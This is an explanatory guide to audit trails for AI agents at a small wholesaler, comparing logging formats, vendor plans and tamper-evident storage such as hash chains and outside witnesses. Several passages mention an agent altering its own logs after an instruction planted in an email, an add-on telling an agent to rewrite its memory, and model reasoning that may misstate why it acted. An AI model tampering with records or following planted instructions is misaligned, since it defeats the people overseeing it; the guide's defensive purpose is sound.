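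Two products can also use the same names to mean different things. Wang and colleagues make this point about agent logs in general. For example, one vendor might give each email its own conversation identifier, while another might use one identifier for a correspondence lasting several weeks.

The conventions are still changing. Their official status is "Development", and Greptime (2026), a database vendor, lists changes in every release from 1.37 to 1.41. One change renamed the field for the model's provider, so a saved search for the old name would miss newer records. OpenTelemetry also advises makers of existing products to keep producing the older version by default, so two products in the same office may use different names. The project has since moved the conventions to a new repository, according to its *Moved* notice. Wang (2026), writing for the vendor TrueFoundry, dates the move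 to June 2026 and found that the new repository had no official release as of 21 August.

The second format is closer to an audit trail. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a record with twelve mandatory fields, including the time with its offset from UTC, the agent's identity and version, a session identifier, the type of action and its outcome. The outcome can be a success, failure, timeout, refusal or referral to a person. An optional field describes any human intervention, including the action the agent would otherwise have taken.

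Another mandatory field shows whether the software wrote the record before, during or after the action. If the only record of an approval dates from after the refund, it cannot show that the approval came first. For actions such as payments in systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, Sharif requires one record of the decision to proceed and another of the result. The wholesaler's agent may fall outside that class, but keeping both records would be useful for its refunds too.

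To protect privacy, Sharif's format prohibits raw inputs and outputs in the audit record and stores hashes instead. In the case of the misdirected invoice, the hash of the search would not show the office manager which customer number the agent had used. A firm that wants the original data has to keep it in a separate, restricted system and link it to the audit record. Hashing also may not keep a short customer number secret, because anyone who knew the exact format of the search could calculate the hash for each possible number and look for a match.

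| Feature | OpenTelemetry conventions | Sharif's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Following and measuring operations | Providing evidence for an audit |
| Link between steps | The operation that started this one | The record immediately before this one |
| Agent identity and version | Included when available | Mandatory |
| Text of prompts and messages | Optional | Hashes only |
| Approval or refusal | No standard field for an agent call | Outcome, reasons for refusal and human intervention |
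| Person acted for | No standard field for an agent call | No standard field |
| Protection against alteration | Outside the conventions | Hash chain, with optional signatures |
| Status | Development | Individual Internet-Draft |

The draft is not an adopted standard, although it appears on the website of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The IETF page for Sharif's first version, from March 2026, lists it as an individual document that has not entered any of the routes to publication. In the revised version, from 19 August 2026, Sharif states an intention for it to become a standard. That version expires on 19 February 2027, and other documents may cite it only as work in progress. A vendor that claims to follow "the IETF standard for agent audit trails" would therefore be wrong.

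For the wholesaler, I would treat OpenTelemetry as a convenient way to export and join records, and Sharif's draft as a source of questions about approvals. With either, the firm would have to ask for details specific to its business, such as invoice numbers.

### Whether to record the model's reasoning

Many models produce text before they act that sets out a plan or gives reasons for a choice. People disagree about whether this text belongs in an audit trail. One of the logging methods that Wang and colleagues review divides each step into intent, observation, inference, evidence and changes of plan. Sharif allows for only a hash of the reasoning. Nian and colleagues build their framework around actions that matter and do not require a record of every internal state of the model.

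Keeping the agent's reasoning text can save an investigator time, and with 200 runs a day, a good lead could save hours. If the reasoning before the wrong search mentions an older email that gives a different customer number, the office manager knows which email to open first. The text may also mention an alternative that the agent rejected, which would not appear in the tool calls.

The agent's reasoning can provide a lead, but it doesn't prove what caused an action. The model generated this text, and it may omit something that influenced the action or give a reason that had no effect. It deserves the same caution as an agent's closing summary. If the wholesaler's agent wrote that it had checked the customer number, the office manager would still need to find that check among the tool calls.

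A better way to test whether the planted email caused the mistake would be to repeat the run in a safe copy of the system, with and without that email. The office manager or the vendor would need to run each version several times, because a model can respond differently to the same input. If the mistake happened often with the email and rarely without it, that would be much stronger evidence than a sentence in the model's reasoning.

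Some tools also reconstruct reasoning after a run. Wang and colleagues describe one, Watson, that derives possible reasoning from an agent's inputs and outputs. They point out that the agent did not produce this text, so it is further removed from the evidence than a recorded explanation. An investigator may find it a useful hypothesis, but anyone who stores it should label it as a reconstruction.

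Logging an agent's reasoning can expose sensitive data. The text can repeat a customer's address, complaint or bank details, creating another copy that the firm has to protect. It can also contain guesses that aren't in the customer database, such as a suggestion that a late payer is in financial difficulty. If the agent has read a password, the text may include that too. Everyone who can open the agent log to fix a fault could then read this information.

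A hash avoids storing a readable copy in the audit trail, but the office manager can't investigate a problem with the hash alone. It is useful only for confirming that the original text, if someone has kept it, hasn't changed. A more practical compromise is to keep reasoning briefly, with restricted access, for the runs where it is most likely to help. At the wholesaler, those might be runs with errors, refunds or customer documents attached to emails.

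Fewer of the logging methods that Wang and colleagues reviewed record reasoning or permissions than record inputs and outputs. They say this is because software can capture inputs and outputs as they pass through it, while the agent has to expose its reasoning and someone has to connect a permission to the action it allowed. For an audit trail, the missing permissions are the bigger problem. The office manager can investigate the wrong invoice from the search, the result and the email without seeing the agent's reasoning. But if the record of a large refund contains no approval, nobody can tell from the agent's reasoning whether anyone authorised it.

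## What common products record on the plans small firms buy

The log fields the wholesaler needs may not be available on its subscription. Vendors often sell the same agent on several plans, and the plan for small teams may include the agent but not the log of what it did. For each plan, the office manager has to find out what the product logs, whether logging is on by default, whether the log includes content such as the text of a message, how long the vendor keeps it, and how the firm can get a copy.

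Vendors revise these terms every few months. The terms that follow applied in the autumn of 2026 unless another date appears.

### OpenAI's ChatGPT

OpenAI sells ChatGPT Business to small teams and ChatGPT Enterprise to larger organisations. Both plans include workspace agents, which staff can build for a recurring task, connect to applications such as email, and run on a schedule. The agents were on by default when they began to reach Business customers in April 2026, according to OpenAI's release notes for that plan, *ChatGPT Business* (2026). They were initially off for Enterprise customers, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*.

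According to OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation*, detailed logs are available only to workspaces on the Enterprise plan and on Edu, the equivalent plan for schools and universities. The logs come from a service called the Compliance Platform.

On those plans, the logs cover much of what an investigator would want. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) lists their contents as of 29 April. They record when a run starts, finishes or fails, when the agent requests a call to a connected application, and when that call ends. They also cover the messages the agent wrote, changes to its triggers, and each time it read or changed its memory. The service also supplies each agent's full configuration and a log of every change to it, so an investigator could see what instructions the agent had on a given day.

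According to the overview, the log stores metadata about calls to other applications, so it may show that the agent called the customer database but not which customer number it searched for. Before paying for Enterprise to get these logs, a buyer should ask for a sample entry.

Customers download the logs as text files, each covering about ten minutes, and 99 per cent of events should reach a file within half an hour. The same event can arrive twice, but it carries an identifier that software can use to remove the duplicate. A firm that didn't remove duplicates could count 11 refunds on a day when the agent made 10.

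OpenAI keeps the logs for 30 days and advises customers who need them for longer to download them continuously. Firms also have to maintain the download. OpenAI released a new system for conversation logs on 5 March 2026 and removed the old one on 5 June, so a firm that set up its download in January and never updated it would have stopped receiving those logs in June.

A Business customer gets much less. According to OpenAI, workspace owners have been able since 6 May 2026 to open an agent in the admin console and see its identifier, recent activity, connected applications, memory files and schedules. They can also see how many people used the agent and how many runs it made over time. At the wholesaler, the console would show about 200 runs on the day of the wrong invoice. None of these items is a record of individual tool calls with their recipients or parameters.

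"Recent activity" could contain more than its name suggests, so the office manager should open it after a test run. But OpenAI did not announce a way for Business customers to export run logs in its release notes between June and 20 August 2026.

A firm cannot rely on the agent's conversations as a record of what it did, because each member of a ChatGPT Business workspace has a private chat history that the owner cannot automatically read. The plan also has no data export, according to OpenAI's *Managing data, sharing, and privacy in ChatGPT Business*. If an agent run by a salesperson sent the wrong document, the office manager would need the salesperson to open or share the conversation.

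A buyer could easily miss these limits. OpenAI's sales page for the product, *Workspace agents*, offers logs for reviewing what agents did, under a heading about enterprise security. But the help page for administrators, *Managing your tenant in Admin Console*, limits workspace audit logs to eligible owners and administrators. It tells those who cannot find the logs to check their role and whether the feature is available to them.

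### Anthropic's Claude

Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans both include Cowork, an agent that works with a user's files and connected applications. Team customers can receive a live feed of events from Cowork, and Enterprise customers can also retrieve transcripts of its sessions.

The feed uses the OpenTelemetry standard. According to Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, it includes an entry for each prompt, tool call, request to the model and error. It also shows whether a user approved each tool action, rejected it, or had already set permissions that let it run automatically. This approval record adds to the standard OpenTelemetry fields and is useful to a firm that wants to check who approved a refund.

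Anthropic sends no events until an administrator enters the address of a collector, a program that receives the events and passes them to storage. The firm decides how long to keep them. If the wholesaler set this up the day after the wrong invoice, it would have no events from the run that went wrong.

Current versions of the desktop application send only metadata by default. For a tool call, this includes whether the call succeeded and how long it took, but not its parameters. Many business applications connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to use outside tools. Anthropic includes the names of the MCP server and tool with the optional details, so the default entry may not show which tool the agent used. Niemi, writing for the log software vendor Elastic, lists those names among the exported fields without mentioning that condition. A firm can make a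 test call to find out which description fits its version.

An administrator can turn on content capture, but only through a setting on each computer, which the firm has to distribute with device management software. The setting covers only Cowork sessions that users start from the desktop application. Sessions started on the web or a phone always send metadata only, and so do scheduled tasks in the cloud, which run without anyone watching.

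Content capture also has gaps. Anthropic's reference for the feed lists separate categories for prompts, model responses and tool details. Tool details include a call's arguments and any error message, but not the result of a successful call. If the agent searched under the right customer number and the database returned the wrong invoice, the tool details would show only the search. The reference lists two more categories, and the office manager should check whether either covers results.

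Metadata can still contain personal information. The events normally include the user's email address and the paths of connected folders, regardless of the content setting. The name of a folder called "Complaints – J. Patel" would appear in full. Some older versions of the desktop application also send prompts, responses and tool inputs unless the firm explicitly turns off content capture.

Each event includes an identifier for the prompt that triggered it, so the office manager can find everything the agent did in response to one request. Event numbers restart when a session resumes, so the manager has to sort by time first. By default, the user's own computer sends the events, so a collector that can be reached only from the office would miss work done at home.

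Enterprise customers can access more content, though only recently for Cowork. Syracuse University's *Claude Cowork* explains that the university had disabled the product for its Enterprise users because Anthropic left Cowork activity out of its audit logs, data exports and Compliance API, which organisations use to retrieve records. At the time, the conversation history was stored only on each user's computer.

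In August 2026 Anthropic added Cowork and its coding agent, Claude Code, to its Compliance API in a beta for Enterprise customers. According to Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*, its servers now hold a transcript of each session, including the prompts, responses, content of tool calls, verified user, identifiers and times. For the misdirected invoice, such a transcript could supply the customer number and the file that came back. The beta excludes some ways of using Claude Code, including on the web and through other companies' cloud services.

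The Enterprise audit log, a separate record, is much less useful for this purpose. An owner can export the past 180 days of entries, but Anthropic excludes the titles and content of chats. The listed events include sign-ins, invitations, file uploads, and the creation or deletion of conversations. An investigator could establish that a conversation existed and when somebody deleted it, but not which tools the agent called.

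Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations* lists dozens of security monitoring products that connect to the Compliance API. The API is available only to Enterprise customers and to developers on the Claude Platform, and for developers it does not include the text of prompts and responses. A Team customer who bought one of these products would have no Compliance API data to use with it.

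On both plans, the owner can request data exports that may contain users' data, according to Anthropic's *Who owns and manages the data of my team?*. Exports once left out Cowork, so a Team customer should check that an export includes a known Cowork session before relying on exports.

Coverage can also differ between products from the same vendor. Claude Tag, which replaced the older Claude application in Slack on 3 August 2026, has no Compliance API coverage and no single log of every action, according to Harmonic Security's *Securing Claude Cowork*. Harmonic, which sells AI security software, recommends running the agent under a service account and treating each connected service's own log as the authoritative record. The wholesaler needs those application logs for the same reason.

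### Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft gives smaller customers more by default. Audit (Standard) includes entries for Copilot, the company's AI assistant for Word, Outlook, Teams and other office applications. Microsoft says a firm that already has auditing on does not need to configure anything else.

Each Copilot log entry records the user, the time, the application, and the files, emails or other content that Copilot opened. It can also include the plugins and agents used, and the model and its version. An administrator can search the entries in Purview, Microsoft's compliance and data protection service, and export the results as a spreadsheet file. If a Copilot answer contained another customer's details, the administrator could start looking for their source in the list of opened files.

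Microsoft also lists a field called "Messages", which shows prompts and responses. A firm that might need the exact wording should open a real entry and check whether the field holds the full text or only a reference to it.

These entries describe a person's interaction with Copilot, but the wholesaler's agent starts when an email arrives, so the firm would need to check whether such a run creates an entry at all. Even if it does, the listed fields show more about what the agent read than about what it did. None of them records the amount of a refund or the recipient of a message, so the firm would have to get those from the payment service and mail server.

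Microsoft keeps the entries for 180 days by default. A more expensive E5 licence extends this to a maximum of 365 days, according to Topedia's *Auditing Copilot agent changes with Microsoft Purview*, a systems engineer's account of tests in early 2026. Those tests covered different entries, which record when administrators publish, update, block or remove agents. For individual agents, the log contained such entries only for those from Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building them. It had none for agents from other companies, although it did record the settings change that disabled them. It also had none for Microsoft's ready-made agents or agents in SharePoint, even when the engineer blocked them.

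Search times were also unpredictable. One search covering 90 days took 3 hours and 20 minutes on one day and 7 minutes on another. These results come from one engineer, and Microsoft may have extended the coverage since. They still give an office manager reason to try a search before an incident, because the entry may not exist and finding it could take an afternoon.

An entry may also omit something it should contain, even in a log that customers have good reason to trust. In August 2025 the security researcher Zack Korman reported that if a user asked Copilot to summarise a file without linking to it, the audit log could omit that Copilot had opened the file. Microsoft fixed the fault that month, and entries from before the fix are now past both the 180-day and 365-day limits. A firm can test for this kind of gap by asking Copilot to summarise a file in several ways, with and without a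 link, and then searching the log for each request.

Monitoring designed for agents costs extra. In a notice to administrators, Microsoft (2026) scheduled two such features for general release between mid-June and the end of July. One shows administrators what agents do with company data and how risky that activity is. The other combines signals from across the firm's systems to detect data leaks and other misuse. Both require Microsoft 365 E7 or a subscription to Agent 365, Microsoft's product for managing agents. The standard subscription also excludes logs of other companies' AI applications, so a firm has to turn on pay-as-you-go billing to get them.

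At least one Microsoft agent, the Azure SRE Agent, logs far more without extra set-up. It helps engineers run cloud systems. According to Microsoft's *Audit Agent Actions*, it automatically records every tool call with its input and output, records people's approvals and rejections, and puts a shared identifier on all the events from one request. A wholesaler would have no use for this agent, but could cite it to a vendor who claims that such a log is impractical.

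### Google Workspace and automation services

A firm that uses Gemini in Google Workspace needs to check the same points for its edition. As with Copilot, a log of employees' conversations with an assistant is different from a log of what an agent did on its own, and the office manager should ask Google about each separately.

In automation services such as Zapier, Make and n8n, a user builds a workflow from fixed steps, and a language model may carry out or choose some of them. The service normally keeps a history of each run, which may include the data passed between steps. In the case of the wrong invoice, this history could be more useful than a chat transcript because it might show the customer number that went into the database step and the file that came out.

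A workflow's history can disappear sooner than the firm expects, and how long it is kept may depend on the plan. If one step hands the whole job to an agent, the history might show only the customer's email going in and the finished reply coming out, so the office manager should look inside that step for the tool calls. A firm that runs n8n on its own server has more control over the records, but it also has to maintain the server and its storage.

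### What two subscriptions would give the wholesaler

Suppose the wholesaler had built its agent on ChatGPT Business or Claude Team. The two actions that matter are fetching the invoice and sending the reply, and the log entry for each needs the six fields from the earlier comparison of a poor and a sufficient record.

On ChatGPT Business, the firm could connect the agent to the mailbox through an agent-owned account, which everyone who runs the agent shares. OpenAI recommends a service account for this rather than an employee's account. The mail server's log would then supply four of the six fields for the reply: the time, the agent's account, the recipient and the message identifier. It would lack the run identifier and the invoice number. The admin console would add a count of runs, but neither of the missing fields.

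If the customer database does not log reads, the agent would leave no record of fetching the invoice. Action coverage would be 50 per cent, because only the email, one of the two actions, would be recorded. Record fidelity for the email would be 67 per cent. The office manager could see which account sent the email and to whom, but could not tell whether the search or the database had gone wrong.

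Suppose the agent ran on Claude Team as a scheduled task in the cloud, under a user account that no employee uses, with a collector already in place. Both tool calls would appear in the feed, so coverage would be 100 per cent. Each entry would include the time, the account and the prompt identifier. If the office manager could match the reply to the mail server's entry, that would add the recipient and the message identifier. The record would then have three of the six fields for fetching the invoice and five for sending the reply, an average fidelity of 67 per cent.

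The Claude feed is better evidence, but it would still lack the customer and invoice numbers. Neither plan's logs would be enough to check the wholesaler's rule that an attached invoice must belong to the recipient.

A single prompt identifier could also cover emails from several customers. If the scheduled task checked the mailbox every 15 minutes, it would run 32 times in an eight-hour day and handle about six emails each time. All the tool calls for those six customers would share one identifier. To get a separate identifier for each email, the firm would need to start the agent once per email.

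Refunds are easier to check. The payment service already records the amount, time and recipient, and the Claude feed records whether a person approved each tool action. The office manager could match the two by time, and with about ten refunds a day, few would be confused with each other. On ChatGPT Business, the agent by default asks for approval before changing anything in a connected application. The wholesaler could keep that setting for refunds and turn it off for routine replies, so nobody has to approve 200 emails a day. However, OpenAI does not include approvals among the items Business owners can see in the console, so the firm should keep its own record of them.

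### What the wholesaler would have to build or buy

The Claude feed requires a collector and somewhere to store the events. The amount of data would be small: 1,600 tool calls a day, with three events per call, would produce 4,800 events. At an assumed two kilobytes each, that is about 10 megabytes a day, or 2.5 gigabytes in a working year. The main cost would be the outside IT company's time to set up the collector, secure it and notice if it stops. A hosted log service would save some of that work for a subscription fee.

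A collector cannot recover details that the product never sends. To get the customer and invoice numbers, the wholesaler could have a developer put a small MCP server between the agent and the customer database, since both products can use custom MCP tools. The server would log each search, the account that made it and the invoice returned, on any plan. The same approach would work for refunds. The server would not record anything the agent did through other connections, so the wholesaler would still need the mail server's log.

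These entries also need a run identifier. On ChatGPT Business, another program can start an agent through OpenAI's API. The API returns the address of the conversation, though this can be empty, and a test version also returns a run identifier. A small program could watch the mailbox, start one run for each email, and save the run identifier with the email's identifier, so that each run can be matched to the email that triggered it.

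Connecting the run to the database search is harder, because OpenAI's identifier may not reach the wholesaler's MCP server. The program could include a separate number for each job in its request, and the server could require that number with every search. The language model would have to copy the number and could copy it wrongly. The server could reduce that risk by rejecting any number that does not belong to an open job, but the model might still send the number of a different open job.

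A firm with a developer could instead build the whole agent. Anthropic says its Agent SDK, a set of software components for building agents, can export logs of prompts, requests and tool results, as well as traces that link the steps, once the developer switches them on. The wholesaler would then control the log but would also have to maintain the agent, which is a large commitment for a firm of 30 people with no technical staff.

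Moving to an Enterprise plan would avoid most of this development work. The office manager should ask for the minimum number of seats, the price for the whole firm and a sample log entry from a run like the wholesaler's. The firm would still have to download ChatGPT Enterprise logs before the 30 days ran out, and Claude Enterprise's Cowork transcripts are still in beta.

For one agent, paying a developer to add logging to the database and refund tools will probably provide more useful evidence than moving 30 people to a larger plan. The larger plan may be the better choice if the firm has many agents, since each new tool would need the same work. Before spending anything, the office manager can give the agent its own account, switch on the database's log of reads if it has one, and run one test to see what the current plan records.

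### The plans compared

| Product and plan | What it records about agents | On by default? | Content | Retention | Export | Date of terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Business | Run and user counts, recent activity, connected applications, schedules | Yes | No documented log of tool calls for owners | No stated period for agent activity | No workspace data export | May to August 2026 |
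| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | Runs, agent messages, calls to applications, triggers, memory, changes to agents | The customer has to set up access | Agent messages, with metadata for calls to applications | 30 days | Text files through the Compliance Platform | April 2026 for contents, autumn 2026 for retention |
| Claude Team and Enterprise: Cowork feed | Prompts, tool calls, approvals, model requests, errors | No, the firm has to enter a collector's address | Metadata only, with optional content for sessions started on the desktop | Set by the firm | Live OpenTelemetry feed | Autumn 2026 |
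| Claude Enterprise: audit log | Sign-ins, account changes, files and conversations created or deleted | No setting described | No chat content | Export covers the past 180 days | Download link by email | Autumn 2026 |
| Claude Enterprise: Compliance API | Cowork and Claude Code sessions, in beta | The customer has to enable it | Prompts, responses and tool calls | Not stated | Programming interface | August 2026 |
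| Microsoft 365 Copilot with Audit (Standard) | User, time, application, content opened, plugins, model | Yes, if auditing is on | Prompts and responses listed, but the firm should check for full text | 180 days, or up to 365 with E5 | Spreadsheet file | Early 2026 for retention, autumn 2026 for contents |
| Microsoft 365 E7 or Agent 365 | Agent activity, data risks and signs of misuse | The customer has to activate the subscription | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Release due by the end of July 2026 |

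## Protecting the records from alteration and loss

Suppose the wholesaler has paid a developer to log every search of its customer database, with the customer number and invoice number in each entry. Those details help only if the entries still exist, unchanged, when a customer complains. A buyer should not assume that a product protects the entries. Nian and colleagues compared earlier work on evaluating, controlling and auditing agents, and found only two approaches that would reveal a changed record.

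### How records become worthless

An agent can damage its own records if its account can write to them. If the wholesaler keeps its log in a shared folder and the agent uses the office manager's login, the agent can edit the log. It might overwrite the file while tidying the folder, or alter it because of an instruction that a stranger planted in an email. Nian and colleagues found a related weakness when they scanned the code of OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant. One add-on instructed the agent to modify a memory file that influences its later behaviour. The scan does not show that anyone exploited this, but an investigator could not treat such a file as a reliable record.

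An administrator can delete records to free up storage, to close a former employee's account or to hide a mistake. At the wholesaler, that administrator could be the office manager or someone at the outside IT company.

Records can also fail to reach the firm's own storage. The exporter, the program that copies them there from the agent's product, may stop working because its password expires, its disk fills up or the vendor changes the format. The agent keeps working, so unless the firm has an alert for when records stop arriving, nobody may notice until an investigator finds them missing.

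Finally, the supplier may close the firm's account over an unpaid bill or a suspected breach of its terms. It might suspend the account because the agent did something alarming, which is when the firm most needs the log. A copy stored with another company would still be available.

### Keeping the agent away from stored logs

The most important rule is that the agent's credentials must not give permission to change or delete stored logs. NIST's general catalogue of security controls includes protecting audit records from unauthorised access, modification and deletion. Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026), a blog post, gives the same advice for agents.

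To apply the rule, the wholesaler could open a storage account with a company that supplies neither the agent nor the office suite. The owner would hold the administrator login, and the office manager would have a read-only login. The exporter would have its own credential, which the agent must not be able to access.

The exporter needs permission to upload files, and on many services that includes permission to replace a file of the same name. Write-once storage, often sold by cloud companies as "object lock" or "immutable storage", prevents this by keeping each file unchanged until a date the firm chooses. Some companies offer one setting that lets a privileged administrator remove the lock and a stricter one that doesn't. The stricter setting protects the records from the owner and the IT company too, but the firm can't correct a mistake until the lock expires, so it should choose the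 retention period before turning the setting on. Closing the account may still destroy locked files, so the owner should ask the provider what happens to them after a missed payment.

The office manager can then test the arrangement by trying to delete a harmless record, first with the agent's account and then with their own, and both attempts should fail.

Separate storage protects a record only after it arrives. In *HANSARD*, a proposed design for investigating systems of many agents, Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026) argue that it is a mistake to secure the storage while trusting whatever produces the records. They would put recorders outside the agent's control, at points it must pass through to act, such as a tool call. The wholesaler's new database log can meet that condition if the agent has no other route to the database and no access to the computer that runs the logging software.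 Anthropic's Cowork feed is more exposed because it is normally sent from the user's computer, and anyone who controls that computer could stop or falsify the events before they reach the locked storage.

### The four levels of integrity

Nian and colleagues use a four-level scale to rate how well a record is protected. The highest level uses a digital signature, a code that software calculates from the record and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but creating one requires the secret key.

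| Level | Protection | Weakness that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0: none | No way to detect a change | Anyone with write access can alter an entry |
| 1: append-only | Users can add entries but not delete or reorder them | Nobody can check a copy of the log for changes |
| 2: hash-chained | Each entry carries a fingerprint that depends on the one before | Someone who controls the whole chain can rebuild it |
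| 3: signed | An outsider can check the entries without relying on the original system | Whoever holds the secret key can sign a false entry |

A buyer should be careful about using this scale to rank products. Append-only storage prevents some changes, whereas a hash chain only makes changes detectable. If the wholesaler kept a hash-chained log in a folder the agent could edit, the agent could delete the whole file, so a plain list in write-once storage would be safer.

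### How a hash chain exposes an edit

Each fingerprint in a hash chain depends on the current record and the previous fingerprint:

*h(i) = H(h(i−1), r(i))*

Here *r(i)* is record number *i*, *h(i)* is its fingerprint (hash), and *H* is the function that calculates the hash. The first record has no predecessor, so the software uses a fixed starting value for *h(0)*.

Real hashes are too long to calculate by hand, but a toy version shows how the chain works. Here, *H* multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the refund amount and keeps the last two digits, starting from 0. The wholesaler's agent issues refunds of 40, 85 and 61. The first fingerprint is 7 × 0 + 40 = 40. The second is 7 × 40 + 85 = 365, which leaves 65. The third is 7 × 65 + 61 = 516, which leaves 16.

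Later, someone changes the second refund from 85 to 25 to hide an overpayment, but leaves the stored fingerprints alone.

| Record | Original refund | Stored fingerprint | Refund after the edit | Recalculated fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 85 | 65 | 25 | 5 |
| 3 | 61 | 16 | 61 | 96 |

An investigator who recalculates the chain gets a fingerprint of 5 for the second record instead of 65, so the first mismatch is there. The third fingerprint no longer matches either, although nobody changed the third refund.

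The toy function is easy to defeat, since a refund of 185 would give the same fingerprint as one of 85. Real systems use functions for which nobody knows a practical way to find such a match. *halo-record*, an open-source package for recording what AI agents do, uses SHA-256, which produces a 64-character fingerprint. It first puts each record into a standard layout, because even an extra space would otherwise change the fingerprint.

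### What a hash chain cannot prove

An editor can hide the change by recalculating all the later fingerprints. In the example, storing 5 and 96 next to the edited refunds produces a valid chain. The editor can also delete the second record and give the refund of 61 a new fingerprint of 41. Removing the last record requires no recalculation, because the first two fingerprints remain correct. Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, describe a signed, hash-chained log for agents that work across organisations. They claim that it reveals deletions from the middle and edits, but do not claim that it reveals deletions from the end.

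An operator who holds a chain can rebuild it after editing a record, just as after deleting one. Without an outside copy of at least one fingerprint, the chain protects only against someone who can change a record but cannot recalculate the rest. The *halo-record* project page therefore goes too far in stating that a chain held by its own operator, although it may be incomplete, proves that nobody has edited it. When the software's developer, Brian Kuan, introduced it on the technology forum Hacker News (as brian_kuan, in *Show HN*), readers asked why an operator who can rebuild the chain after a deletion could not also do so after an edit.

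Signatures make a log harder to rebuild, because anyone who alters it also needs the secret key. But if the wholesaler signs its own log, it can rebuild the log and sign it again. A signature is therefore most useful to an outsider when someone other than the firm holds the key.

Neither method can detect that a record was never written. If the agent issues a refund while the recorder is down, the next entry follows the last one before the failure with no visible gap. Sardianos and colleagues propose numbering each record at the moment of capture. If the stored entries run 41, 42, 44, an investigator can tell that 43 is missing. This detects records lost on the way to storage, but not actions that bypassed the recorder and so never got a number.

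The wholesaler can find some missing records by comparing totals. If the payment service lists ten refunds and the agent log has nine, one is missing. The same comparison works for sent emails, but not for database searches if the database doesn't log reads. *Mandato* (2026), a proposal for controlling and recording agents' actions, sets out a plan for a stricter test, which is to restart the recorder or interrupt a service it depends on, then work out what share of the calls that arrived have a log record. The target is 100 per cent, which is not a measured result. The office manager could try a smaller version by asking the IT company to restart the exporter during a few test runs and then counting the records.

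### Adding an outside witness

A witness is a person or service outside the operator's control that periodically stores the number of records in the chain and the latest hash. In the refund example, the witness would store a count of 3 and a hash of 16. If someone later edited the second refund and rebuilt the chain, the latest hash would be 96 instead of 16. If someone deleted the second record, the count would fall to 2. Adding a fake record would restore the count, but with a real hash function the latest hash would still differ.

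Because the chain keeps growing, the investigator compares the witness's hash with the one now stored at the same position. Someone could still alter records added since the last checkpoint and rebuild the chain undetected. If the only checkpoint is at the end of each day, someone could rewrite the record of a morning refund that afternoon. With hourly checkpoints, at most about 200 of the wholesaler's 1,600 daily tool calls would be unprotected at any time.

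A witness can show that someone rebuilt the chain, but it cannot restore the original records or reveal an action that was never recorded. The wholesaler still needs a protected copy to restore the records from, and a comparison with the payment service to find missing actions.

The witness receives only the count and the hash, which reveal nothing about the customers. The *halo-record* software lets anyone run a witness, but one run by the wholesaler would not convince a sceptical customer. A simple alternative would be to email the two numbers each evening to the wholesaler's outside accountant, as long as nobody at the wholesaler can delete messages from the accountant's mailbox. The accountant would also need to notice if an email did not arrive, because a missing checkpoint is a warning sign.

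Kuan hopes to fund *halo-record* by selling a hosted witness service. A Hacker News reader objected that no well-known organisation was hosting a witness. Kuan agreed that only someone outside the vendor could be the witness and asked who it should be.

The project is at an early stage. In late August 2026, Help Net Security's *Halo-record* quoted Kuan describing the project's adopters as mostly engineers and security researchers "kicking the tires". He had told Hacker News readers that he was a marketer by training and had built the software with some help from Claude. Anyone can read the code, but a firm without a developer would struggle to check or repair it.

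The package accepts OpenTelemetry records and gateway logs, so a developer could connect it to some products the firm already uses. But it stores hashes and redacted summaries instead of the original inputs, so the wholesaler would have to keep the originals elsewhere, as with the IETF draft.

### What it costs to check and record each action

Nian and colleagues measured a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds when they tested Aegis, a program that Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026) describe in *AEGIS*. That delay covers much more than writing a record. Before a tool call goes ahead, Aegis extracts the call's contents, sends them to a checking service, looks for signs of risk and applies the firm's rules. It then signs the record and adds it to a hash chain.

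In the test, 95 per cent of calls took at most 14.7 extra milliseconds, and 99 per cent took at most 23.1. At the median delay per call, one of the wholesaler's eight-call runs would take about 66 milliseconds longer, which a customer waiting for an email would not notice.

Hashing and signing probably account for little of the delay. *Authenticated Workflows* (2026) reports that, on an eight-core computer, creating a signature took about 0.1 milliseconds and updating a hash chain less than 0.015 milliseconds. Nguyen and Husain measured about 0.17 milliseconds per request for their checks and log together, but they ran everything in one process, without the network delays of a real deployment.

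False refusals could take up more of the wholesaler's time. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a curated test, but it also wrongly flagged 1.2 per cent of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, it would flag about 19 of the wholesaler's 1,600 calls a day, and someone would have to review them. The rate might differ for customer emails and refunds, since the test calls were mainly technical requests such as database queries and file reads. A recorder that doesn't block anything avoids false refusals.

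*Authenticated Workflows* describes writing the audit log in the background so that the agent does not have to wait, but a software crash could then lose entries not yet saved. For refunds, the wholesaler could require the tool to save a record of the request before issuing the refund, and to stop if it cannot. The agent would be unable to issue refunds while storage was down, but with only ten a day, the office manager could handle them by hand.

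### Which protection a firm of 30 needs

Signed records are most useful when someone outside the firm needs to check them. Kuan argues that customers should not have to trust a vendor's own logs. He told Help Net Security that some standards now require records that reveal tampering, and that insurers were starting to ask about them. He hopes to sell a witness service, so his claims about demand need independent support.

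AMD, Intel and Microsoft also support TRACE, an open specification for signed records backed by security features in computer chips. Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* reports that its software library had almost 135,000 downloads in ten weeks. Automated systems can download the same package repeatedly, so that figure does not show how many organisations use it. The wholesaler cannot add chip-backed evidence to an agent that runs on a vendor's servers, so the vendor would have to supply it.

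Separate write-once storage is enough for most of the wholesaler's needs. The most likely threats at a firm this size are probably an account with too much access, an accidental deletion or a broken exporter. Signing the logs prevents none of these, and it gives the firm a secret key to protect and replace. The payment service and mail server also keep records that the office manager normally cannot rewrite. In a dispute over a refund, the payment service's entry would probably be more persuasive than a log the wholesaler signed itself.

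| Purpose | Protection to choose |
|---|---|
| Fixing a fault in the agent | The product's ordinary log |
| Finding out how a wrong invoice went out | Separate write-once storage, checked against the application logs |
| Investigating the office manager or the IT company | Storage under the owner's control, with a lock that administrators cannot remove |
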